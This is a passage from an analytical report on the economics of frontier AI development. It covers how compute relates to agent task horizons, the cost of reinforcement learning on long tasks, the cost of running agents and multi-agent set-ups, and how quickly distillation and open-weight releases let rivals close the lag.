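The evidence so far doesn't single out any one row. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejected an S-shaped curve, because growth showed no sign of slowing and it is almost impossible to tell from the early part of such a curve where it will level off. But those fits plot the horizon against time, and compute and methods were both improving, so they don't isolate the effect of compute. The Llama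 and Qwen data suggest falling elasticity, while the speed-up since 2024 suggests a steeper exponent. A constant elasticity somewhere between 0.45 and 0.8 is a reasonable working assumption for the next few doublings, but a poor one for the next ten.

### Equal multiples are not equally hard

A single figure for the compute needed per doubling also holds only if every doubling is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis found a flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, which is evidence against this.

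Nguyen and Fithian borrowed their method from educational testing, where statisticians estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. A flexible curve then relates the time a human needs for each task to the task's estimated difficulty. To check the curve, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their versions beat the straight-line method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and the methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

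When they rescaled each model's estimated ability to fit METR's axis, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R-squared of 0.996. Their own corrected horizons matched less well. METR's straight-line fit thus seems to track a general ability score, expressed in hours. This changes what the elasticity means, because a power law between compute and METR's horizon then roughly means that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of ability. The number of hours that ability corresponds to depends on the curve used to convert it.

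In a hypothetical example, each tenfold increase in compute lets an agent handle tasks one notch harder. Difficulty rises by half a notch as tasks lengthen from three to 30 minutes, and by two notches from 30 minutes to five hours. The first tenfold gain in the horizon would then take 3.2 times the compute, and the second would take 100 times. An average elasticity would hide this difference. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 belong to roughly the generation of models whose horizons lay on or near the flat stretch, which is one more reason not to rely on 0.454 for tasks that take days.

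Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, extends the objection, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size. If so, it makes no sense to ask whether AI is improving exponentially in absolute terms. The lag between two developers, measured in months, is still meaningful despite this criticism, as it is despite errors in the human task times.

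Past doublings are therefore not a reliable guide to how much compute the next one will take. METR's data covered tasks of up to about 30 hours when Nguyen and Fithian analysed them, and they see no reason why the relationship between task length and difficulty should stay the same for longer tasks. If difficulty rises steeply somewhere between a week and a month of work, every developer could slow down there, and rivals with much less compute would catch up in the length of task their agents can manage. If difficulty instead barely rises over another range of task lengths, a lead of a few months could separate an agent that manages a week's work from one that manages a year's.

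## What long tasks cost to train on and to run

The elasticity of 0.454 comes from models that had little reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Newer agents learn much of what they can do by practising tasks this way, and long tasks cost more than short ones both to practise and to run afterwards. A developer has to pay for training before it earns anything from a model, but customers can pay to run it, so the two costs affect the number of frontier developers differently.

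### One signal from a long attempt

An agent that practises a task usually gets one signal at the end, a pass or a fail. That signal carries at most one bit of information, however long the task would take a person. But a longer task takes more compute to attempt. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. For each task, it plots the successful run that used the fewest tokens against the time a skilled person would need. The number of tokens rises as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long takes between five and ten times as many tokens.

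Long attempts also fail more often, and failures can be useless for training. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the agent tries each task several times, often eight, and training favours the attempts that beat the group's average. If all eight fail, there is nothing to favour. The table works this out for an agent with a one-hour horizon, using METR's success curve with β at 0.86:

| Task length | Chance of success | Groups of eight with mixed results | Tokens per useful group, compared with one-hour tasks |
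|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 99% | 1 |
| 10 hours | 12% | 64% | 8 to 15 times |
| 100 hours | 1.9% | 14% | 180 to 710 times |

This treats all tasks of one length as equally hard, but some ten-hour tasks will be easy enough to learn from and others will be too hard. Even a group of attempts with mixed results shows only which attempts worked, not which of several thousand steps made the difference. Training therefore also reinforces pointless steps in successful attempts.

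### Effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report put this cost into a single number, the effective horizon length. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, an Alignment Forum discussion, describes it as a multiplier on the number of samples needed to train a model. It depends on how far ahead the training has to look for rewards, among other things. Training compute is then

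C = H × D × c

where H is the effective horizon length, D is the number of samples the model would need if feedback came at once, and c is the computing operations per sample. Suppose D is 10^12 and c is 10^13. With H at 1, training takes 10^25 operations. With H at 10, the same model takes 10^26. If H rises in proportion to task length, practising tasks ten times as long costs ten times as much compute, before any increase in the size of the model.

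H is hard to estimate. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* says it is more likely than not that the data a model needs grows in proportion to its size, but finds no easy way to estimate the multiplier for long tasks. Researchers can fit scaling laws to the task, which means paying for much of the training first, or reason about how long feedback takes to arrive.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the idea on a toy problem. A small network labelled handwritten digits and got a reward of 1 for each correct label. The digits were unrelated, so the researchers lengthened the task artificially by giving each label credit for later rewards as well as its own. The weight on those later rewards was multiplied by 1 − 2/(h+1) with every step. At a horizon of h = 1, only the label's own reward counted. At h = 256, the longest horizon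 they tried, the multiplier was about 0.992, so hundreds of irrelevant rewards added noise to the training signal for each label.

The best model size N for a training budget C follows a power law, N = k·C^m. A longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient k and left the exponent m alone, so a longer task multiplies the compute needed for training by roughly the same factor for small and large models. If the exponent had changed, that factor would have depended on model size, and a trend measured on small models would be a poor guide to frontier models.

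The number of samples grew less than proportionally with the horizon h, because one part of it was fixed and only the rest was proportional to h. In an invented example, a task needs one million samples plus 10,000 for each unit of h. Going from h = 10 to h = 100 raises the total from 1.1 million to 2 million, or 1.8 times. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it from 11 million to 101 million, or 9.2 times. Assuming strict proportionality therefore overstates the increase for short tasks but is nearly right for very long ones.

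Every label in the digit experiment got a reward immediately, so the experiment doesn't account for rare rewards. Allowing for them would push the estimated compute for long agent tasks back up. The kind of task also seems to matter as much as its length. *Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?* fits a separate power law for each of several logics, relating the amount of training needed to the depth of the argument, and the exponent rises as the logic gets richer. An argument ten times as deep needs ten times the training if the exponent is 1, and about 32 times if it is 1.5.

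### Environments, tasks and attempts

Work on language-model agents in 2026 has measured which kinds of practice are worth paying for. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and varied three quantities separately: the number of environments, the number of tasks, and the number of attempts at each task. An environment is the setting in which an agent acts, such as a code repository or a website, with its tools and its way of checking results. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the success rate, and the part of it that training can remove fell as a power of each quantity. For an 8-billion-parameter model on maths and coding, the exponents were:

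| What the developer adds | Exponent | Increase needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 5.4 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 14 times |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | about 550 times |

The last figure is far outside the experiment's 32-fold range, but the order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject. He and colleagues claim only the order, not the exact values. In one comparison, dividing the practice differently left two training runs with identical compute 14 percentage points apart in success rate.

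Most of the benefit of new environments came from different ones, such as another repository or another app. New problems inside the same repository had an exponent of only 0.07. This affects who can enter the field, because a developer short of chips could still do well with a large and varied stock of environments, while a developer with many chips but few environments would waste much of its compute. Software can generate some of that variety. By He and colleagues' estimate, generated environments can outnumber real ones about nine to one before results start to collapse, compared with little more than one to one for generated attempts.

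Their recipe for using ten times the compute is to train on 2.2 times as many environments and 1.9 times as many tasks, with 1.3 times as many attempts per task and a model 1.8 times as large. Training this way was up to 1.7 times as efficient as the usual practice of adding attempts.

Giving the agent more steps per attempt also helps only up to a point. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) capped the number of interactions an agent could have with its environment during training. As they raised the cap, success rose and then levelled off, while compute kept rising in proportion to the cap. Their controller keeps the cap a little above the number of interactions within which 90% of recent successful attempts finished. On AppWorld, a test of agents that use everyday apps, this saved up to 25% of the tokens and gave better results than fixed or steadily rising caps.

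### A bill for month-long tasks

These experiments used short tasks and small models. A rough calculation shows what the same amount of practice would cost on long ones. The runs that He and colleagues used to compare environments and tasks each had about two million attempts. AISI has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Suppose tokens cost $1 per million, an invented price, and rise with task length as AISI found:

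| Task length | Tokens per attempt | Cost of two million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 30 million | $61 million |
| One working month | 130 to 250 million | $270 million to $510 million |
| One working year | 0.8 to 3 billion | $1.5 billion to $6.1 billion |

Developers would not train models on such tasks from scratch or in such numbers, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. They still show where cost becomes a barrier. A well-funded start-up could pay for the training in the first row, but only a few companies could pay for that in the last row, and they would need many experiments to get it right.

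Time could become a limit before money does. Those runs updated the model 1,000 times, and each update needs finished attempts. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a task that takes a person a month would take the agent 33 hours, and 1,000 updates in a row would take almost four years. Developers can shorten the wait by starting new attempts before the last update is complete, but the agent then learns from the attempts of a slightly older version of itself. More chips would barely shorten the delay, because they allow more attempts at once but don't speed up each attempt, so the delay would hold back the richest developer as much as its near-peers.

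### What softens the cost of training

Rewarding the agent partway through a task is the obvious remedy. When He and colleagues added at least three checkable intermediate signals to each attempt, the agent learned as much as it would have from 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts without them. That could cut the token bill by up to half. But with the number of attempts held fixed, the same change lowers the reducible loss by only 4% to 8%, because the exponent on attempts is so small. Intermediate rewards are also hard to write for work where nobody can tell until the end whether a step was right.

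Skills carried over from shorter tasks probably matter more. An agent that can already debug a program does not have to relearn debugging from occasional successes on a month-long project. Several groups now start training with short attempts and gradually lengthen them. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents that started with a large interaction budget fell into redundant reasoning, while those on a gradual schedule matched or beat commercial models on 27 tasks. A gradual schedule keeps training tasks in the first two rows of the table of mixed results above. As the agent's horizon grows, a task that once gave a useful result in 14% of groups moves up the table.

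Gradual training removes most of the cost of failed attempts, but the developer still has to pay for the tokens in every attempt, and longer tasks use more of them. These attempts are ordinary runs of the agent, so a developer that can run agents cheaply can also train them cheaply.

### What an hour of work costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord asked whether agents were becoming more expensive to run as their horizons lengthened. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% horizon, divided by that horizon. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, a $20 attempt at a task that takes a person two hours works out to $10 an hour.

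METR explained that its published horizons show the best a model can do regardless of cost, so it lets agents run until more tokens stop helping. It sometimes stops just as performance levels off and sometimes spends many times more than it needed to, so it could not simply give Ord its total spending on each model. Ord instead used METR's log-log chart of horizon against spending per task for several models. On such a chart, each constant hourly cost is a diagonal line, and the line that just touches a model's curve shows the model's lowest hourly cost. Ord also marked the point where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%, which is closer to what METR's headline figures describe.

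Human engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour. The models' lowest hourly rates ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Rates were far higher near the top of each model's range. Grok 4's hourly rate rose to $13, and GPT-5's rose from about $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 per attempt, and half of those attempts fail. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable increases in inference compute, but warned that METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of the older o1.

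A reply on LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, used METR's public data on individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For successful attempts at tasks close to each model's horizon, it divided the cost of the tokens by the cost of the human work. The ratio was roughly 3% for the latest models, with no upward trend from model to model. Even counting only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, the horizon doubled about every three months.

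Most of the disagreement is about how to interpret the spending on METR's chart, which is a cap applied to every task. The cap has to be high enough to cover the most expensive success that still affects the fitted horizon. For GPT-5, that meant dividing a budget large enough for four-hour tasks by a horizon of 1.6 hours. The model's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method required a budget of more than $10. Across models, the overstatement ranged from 9-fold to 64-fold, which is too erratic to show a trend.

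The reply has the better data, but it probably understates the cost because models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any length. At 3% of human wages, a 12-hour task that would cost $1,440 in wages costs about $43 in tokens. Even if the true figure were several times higher, cost would not explain why horizons have grown.

### Paying for retries

The cost of a success also includes the failures before it. *Agent economics*, a back-of-the-envelope model on LessWrong, assumes that an agent's chance of success halves with every additional horizon's length of work. The cost per success then rises exponentially with task length, while human cost rises only in proportion. With attempts at 3% of the human cost, the agent loses its advantage at about five times its horizon, and halving the price of tokens moves that point only to about six times. (Its author revised the model after a comment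 from Ord.)

METR's measured curve is much flatter. With β at 0.86, the agent would stay cheaper than a person up to about 57 times its horizon, and halving the price would extend that to about 130 times. The real limit must be well below this, because retries help only if the agent sometimes succeeds and somebody can recognise the success. GPT-5 failed every attempt on a third of the tasks near its horizon, and more retries would not have fixed those. But when a program can check the work, a customer with the time and money for retries can use a model for tasks longer than its 50% horizon.

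Allowing more tokens per attempt also lengthens the horizon. AISI estimated that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts frontier models' 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks from roughly two hours to 14. The horizon grows sevenfold when the token limit grows twentyfold, an elasticity of about 0.65. If that elasticity held for a rival with the same methods but a tenth of the leader's training compute, the rival could match the leader's horizon by using about five times as many tokens on each task.

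A smaller developer can thus replace part of a giant training run with a higher running cost, but how well this works depends on the model and the task. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the leader benefits most from the same increase. The gains are also largest where an agent can check its own work. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise finds that extra tokens stop helping at different points for different models and across its seven benchmarks.

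Long tasks make testing more expensive too. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks far longer than any in METR's earlier suite, in an update whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Testing one model on the 20-hour attack in AISI's suite would take at least 240 million tokens, at about eight attempts per task. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs, a recent model could use up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. Stopping a test earlier can make a model look weaker than it is and two developers look closer than they are.

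Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that the price of any given ability soon falls. A task that only the best-funded customers can afford this year may be routine in two years.

### Many agents on one problem

A developer can also put many agents to work on the same problem. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested this at Meta on 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Each agent had its own graphics chip, and the score was the percentage of the human leaderboard that the system would have beaten:

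| Set-up | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Four agents | 71.2% | 76.5% |
| Eight agents | 71.8% | 76.0% |
| Eight agents that share nothing | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| Eight agents with a newer model | 81.5% | 83.1% |

The agents normally built on each other's best solutions. When they couldn't, eight agents scored almost the same as one. Increasing the number of agents from four to eight made hardly any difference, whereas replacing Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 raised the score after a day by almost ten points. Gemini 3.1 did as well in three hours as Gemini 3.0 did in 24.

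Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the results for one, two, four and eight agents, P = 100·g/(g + 1), with

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

where N is the number of agents, t is hours and the logarithms are to base 10. It explains 98% of the variation. After 24 hours it gives 74% for eight agents, 82% for 80 and 86% for 800, although nobody has tested the last two. The reliability of the score mattered as much as the number of agents. When the agents graded their own work, eight of them reached only 56.8% after a day and made no further progress by the third.

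Mathematics has a more reliable grader, because a computer can check a proof. Live Science reported in September 2026, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of work for a single agent. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. If Buckmaster is right, those hours leave out part of the cost of finding the approach.)

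At a hypothetical $10 per agent-hour, the proof would have cost $8.8 million, which many companies could afford. Running 10,000 agents at once is harder. If the work could be divided perfectly, a developer with 1,000 agents would have needed 37 days, and one with 100 would have needed a full year. The Kaggle results suggest that having fewer agents slows the work less than this, because the last few thousand agents add little, but proofs may differ from competitions.

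Other discoveries don't need such a fleet. Anthropic reported in July 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of usage, enough to pay one expert for five months at Ord's $120 an hour. A university department could pay for work like this if it had access to the model, but someone must already have paid to train the model.

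### Who pays for each cost

Training on long tasks raises F, the fixed cost of staying at the frontier in the entry model, so the market can support fewer developers. Gradual training and varied environments limit the increase, and the time that long attempts take limits how much faster the leader can move by spending more. But a developer that cannot pay for training on month-long tasks will have to get the resulting skills from another developer's model.

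The cost of running agents for customers is a much lower barrier. Each task brings in revenue as well as a token bill, so a developer can start small and rent more chips as orders come in. Because running an agent costs a few per cent of what a human would cost for the same task, a supplier whose agents need five times as many tokens as the leader's could still make a profit, provided that customers value the work at something near human wages. Competition would shrink that profit, since the leader could cut its price until the less efficient developer lost money.

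When agents do a developer's own research, no customer pays for the tokens, so the running costs become part of F. A smaller developer could still afford a single $8.8 million project and could rent enough computing power for it almost at once. Keeping 10,000 agents at work all year would cost $876 million at the same invented price, before any training. Extra agents on one problem bring diminishing returns, so a developer with ten times as many agents would gain most by working on ten problems at once.

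## How quickly methods and models spread to rivals

A developer that cannot afford a frontier training run can still narrow the gap with the leaders by using work they have already paid for. It can read their papers, hire their researchers, download openly released models, and train its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Every developer also gets more computing power per dollar as chips improve. A smaller budget may leave a developer a few months or several years behind, depending partly on how well these channels work.

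### How followers gain without matching the leader's spending

Cheaper hardware is the slowest channel. If compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, a constant budget takes almost seven years to buy ten times as much compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that learns all of them would need a tenth of the compute for the same ability in under two years.

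Methods spread through papers, published code, and researchers who move between companies. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. A researcher who moves may also know which experiments failed. Papers seldom report this, and knowing it can save a rival the cost of repeating them.

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can run the model or train it further. In July 2026 the five models with the most weekly traffic on OpenRouter were all Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A newcomer can start from such a model and skip pretraining, but it doesn't learn how the model was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of training data that the standard definition of open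 source requires.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many tasks, keeps the answers that pass some check, and trains the student to predict them token by token. A developer with access to the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone.

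Learning from a teacher model's attempts is especially useful for long tasks, where reinforcement learning often gets only a pass or a fail at the end of an attempt. A teacher's successful attempt gives the student an example to imitate at every step. It is also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on a simulated network attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, 10,000 runs would cost $850,000, compared with the $61 million estimated above for two million practice attempts at 20-hour tasks.

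In its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The model scored 47% on a mathematics competition after direct reinforcement learning and 73% when trained on R1's outputs instead.

Distillation can transfer only what appears in the original model's outputs, though. Developers of closed models usually forbid customers to train competing models on those outputs, and often hide the model's full reasoning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint test by British and American government institutes, in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat other open-weight models on offensive cyber tasks but could not manage the hardest exploits. The article suggests distillation as a possible reason for this shortfall. That would make sense if American models refuse many requests for exploits,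 leaving few examples to train on, but nobody outside Moonshot can check this without its training data.

### What slows the spread

Developers now treat their methods as trade secrets. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. Anthropic evidently thinks rivals do not yet know these details and could use them.

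American export controls limit sales of advanced chips to China, so they restrict Chinese developers' compute more than their knowledge. The newsletter Interconnects reported in July 2026 that Chinese laboratories had far less compute than American ones. They could put a larger share of it into training, because AI adoption started later in China and they needed fewer chips to serve customers. The newsletter still ranked Moonshot's best model third in the world, behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's and ahead of those from SpaceXAI and Meta.

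Developers can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts, selling a model only to selected customers or delaying its release, because rivals cannot train on outputs they never see. User feedback may be even harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could gain a clear technical advantage by running reinforcement learning directly on what their users do. A company that only publishes weights does not see how most people use its model.

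### Methods that pay off at scale

Even a method that everyone knows may be worth more to a large developer than to a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by rebuilding a decade of improvements in language models. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model encodes word positions. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

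Most changes made training less than twice as efficient. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, they made it 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, far more than any gain in these small experiments.

The researchers found most of the missing gain when they trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's loss fell more steeply as compute grew. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one, where b is larger than a. To match a new-method run that uses compute C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(b/a), so

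gain from the new method ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If a and b were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the move to transformers improves efficiency by a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training text by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose effects depend on the amount of compute, make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 operations, which takes one modern AI chip less than a minute, the whole decade of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than cheaper hardware gave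 over a similar period.

The effect on a smaller developer depends on how much less compute it has. If the gain follows a straight line between those two totals on a logarithmic chart, it rises about 2.3-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. A developer with half the frontier's compute would then get 78% of the gain, and one with a hundredth would get 19%. Scale dependence is therefore a serious handicap for a university but matters little to a developer with nearly as much compute as the frontier.

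Small developers may also struggle to discover such methods, because an improvement that helps at large scale can show little benefit in a small experiment. They can copy the method once a larger developer has shown that it works.

The study also weakens the assumption that a developer with a fixed budget will keep gaining 2.8-fold a year from better methods. A series of ever larger transformers with the same modern design improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. A developer that already uses transformers would therefore not get the 63% yearly gain.

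These figures extrapolate from the experiments to far larger training runs, so a small error in the slope of the LSTM's trend would change the factor of 352 considerably. The study also leaves out better training data and reinforcement learning, which both matter for agents. Either could help small developers more or less than transformers did.

### How much comes from private methods

A rival might have the leader's published methods and still lack its unpublished ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much those are worth from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They explained each model's score on the exam MMLU-Pro with the equation

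log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the score to its shortfall from 100%. The period term captures methods that spread to everyone, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder is specific to the model. A term of x is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x/0.79). For example, DeepSeek's term of 0.28 is equivalent to having 2.3 times the compute of a typical small developer, and Microsoft's term of 1.41 is equivalent to having 61 times as much.

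Compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Between Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last, the score rose from 30% to 85%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. More compute contributed 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and the developer 0.3. GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than other OpenAI models, which reduced the gain by 1.3.

Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among the major developers, the smallest training run that reached a score of 15% shrank 50-fold in the period studied, with shared and private methods contributing about equally. Nvidia's Minitron 4B set the new low. Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller model to imitate the original. The study counts only the compute used in that last stage, so part of the measured efficiency comes from distilling a larger model whose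 own training compute isn't included.

For a small developer, a competent model is therefore getting much cheaper, but a frontier model is not. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. Their evidence on the leaders' secrets is weaker than the headline finding implies. The developer terms for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have margins of error so wide that they could be zero. The compute figures for closed models are outsiders' estimates, although leaving those models out gave similar results. The study also excludes reasoning models, so it would not detect a secret about reinforcement learning.

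More recent data are more favorable to followers. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. For GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, Epoch gives a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25. The two models score 148 and 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Moonshot thus came close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. If better methods reduce the compute needed 3.5-fold a year, they would explain a factor of only 1.8 over those months. Distillation and Moonshot's own methods may explain the remaining factor of six, unless the compute estimates are wrong or the benchmarks overstate Kimi's capabilities.

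### Three months, four months or six

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best models overall by an average of three months since January 2023. Its next estimate, for January to May 2026, was four months. These estimates are a useful guide to Chinese developers too, since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The table compares several with a leading closed model of the same date, using Epoch AI's 2026 scores:

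| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | Leading closed model at the time | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 142 | o3 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B (updated) | July 2025 | 146 | Grok 4 | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 141 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 152 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158 |

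*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest measurement, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Amazon has one of the largest capital budgets in the world, so lack of money cannot explain Ergo's three extra months of lag.

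In June, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended the trend on another Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero on the day of Raschka's measurement. Dborin did not believe the forecast. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. On the index Dborin used for the forecast, Kimi K3.1 Pro still trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

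Analysts disagree on whether open models' lag is shrinking. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculates that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index fell from almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has been wider since.

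### Why the same model can have several lags

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, helps explain the disagreement. Several groups tested it, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
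| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| 20-hour simulated attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because tests measure different things and partly because developers can see the questions on some of them. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests. Developers can also choose which results to publish. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, and beat Claude Fable 5 on 12.

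The estimated lag also depends on the rule for calling two models equal. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and looks for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The open-weight model counts as equal if it wins in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. Requiring it to have a higher score outright would raise the average lag from four months to six.

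The lag also depends on when it is measured, because an open-weight leader falls one day further behind every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. An average over many days is therefore longer than the lag on release days.

### Models that the public cannot see

All of these lags compare public models, but leading developers often have better ones that they have not released. If the leader waits u months between finishing a model and releasing it, and the follower waits v months, then

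true lag = public lag + u − v

The lag between public releases is accurate only if the leader and the follower wait equally long to release a finished model, and followers usually have less reason to wait. Moonshot, for example, announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by the end of the month. Anthropic, by contrast, gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone on 9 June. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 about six months after that public release, which was about eight months after Mythos Preview first became available and even longer after Anthropic finished it.

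Secrecy also lengthens the lag. Rivals can't start distilling a model until they can get its outputs, so each month of delay before release postpones distillation by a month. Methods still spread in the meantime as researchers change jobs, and several developers may find the same method independently.

### Do followers lag more on long tasks?

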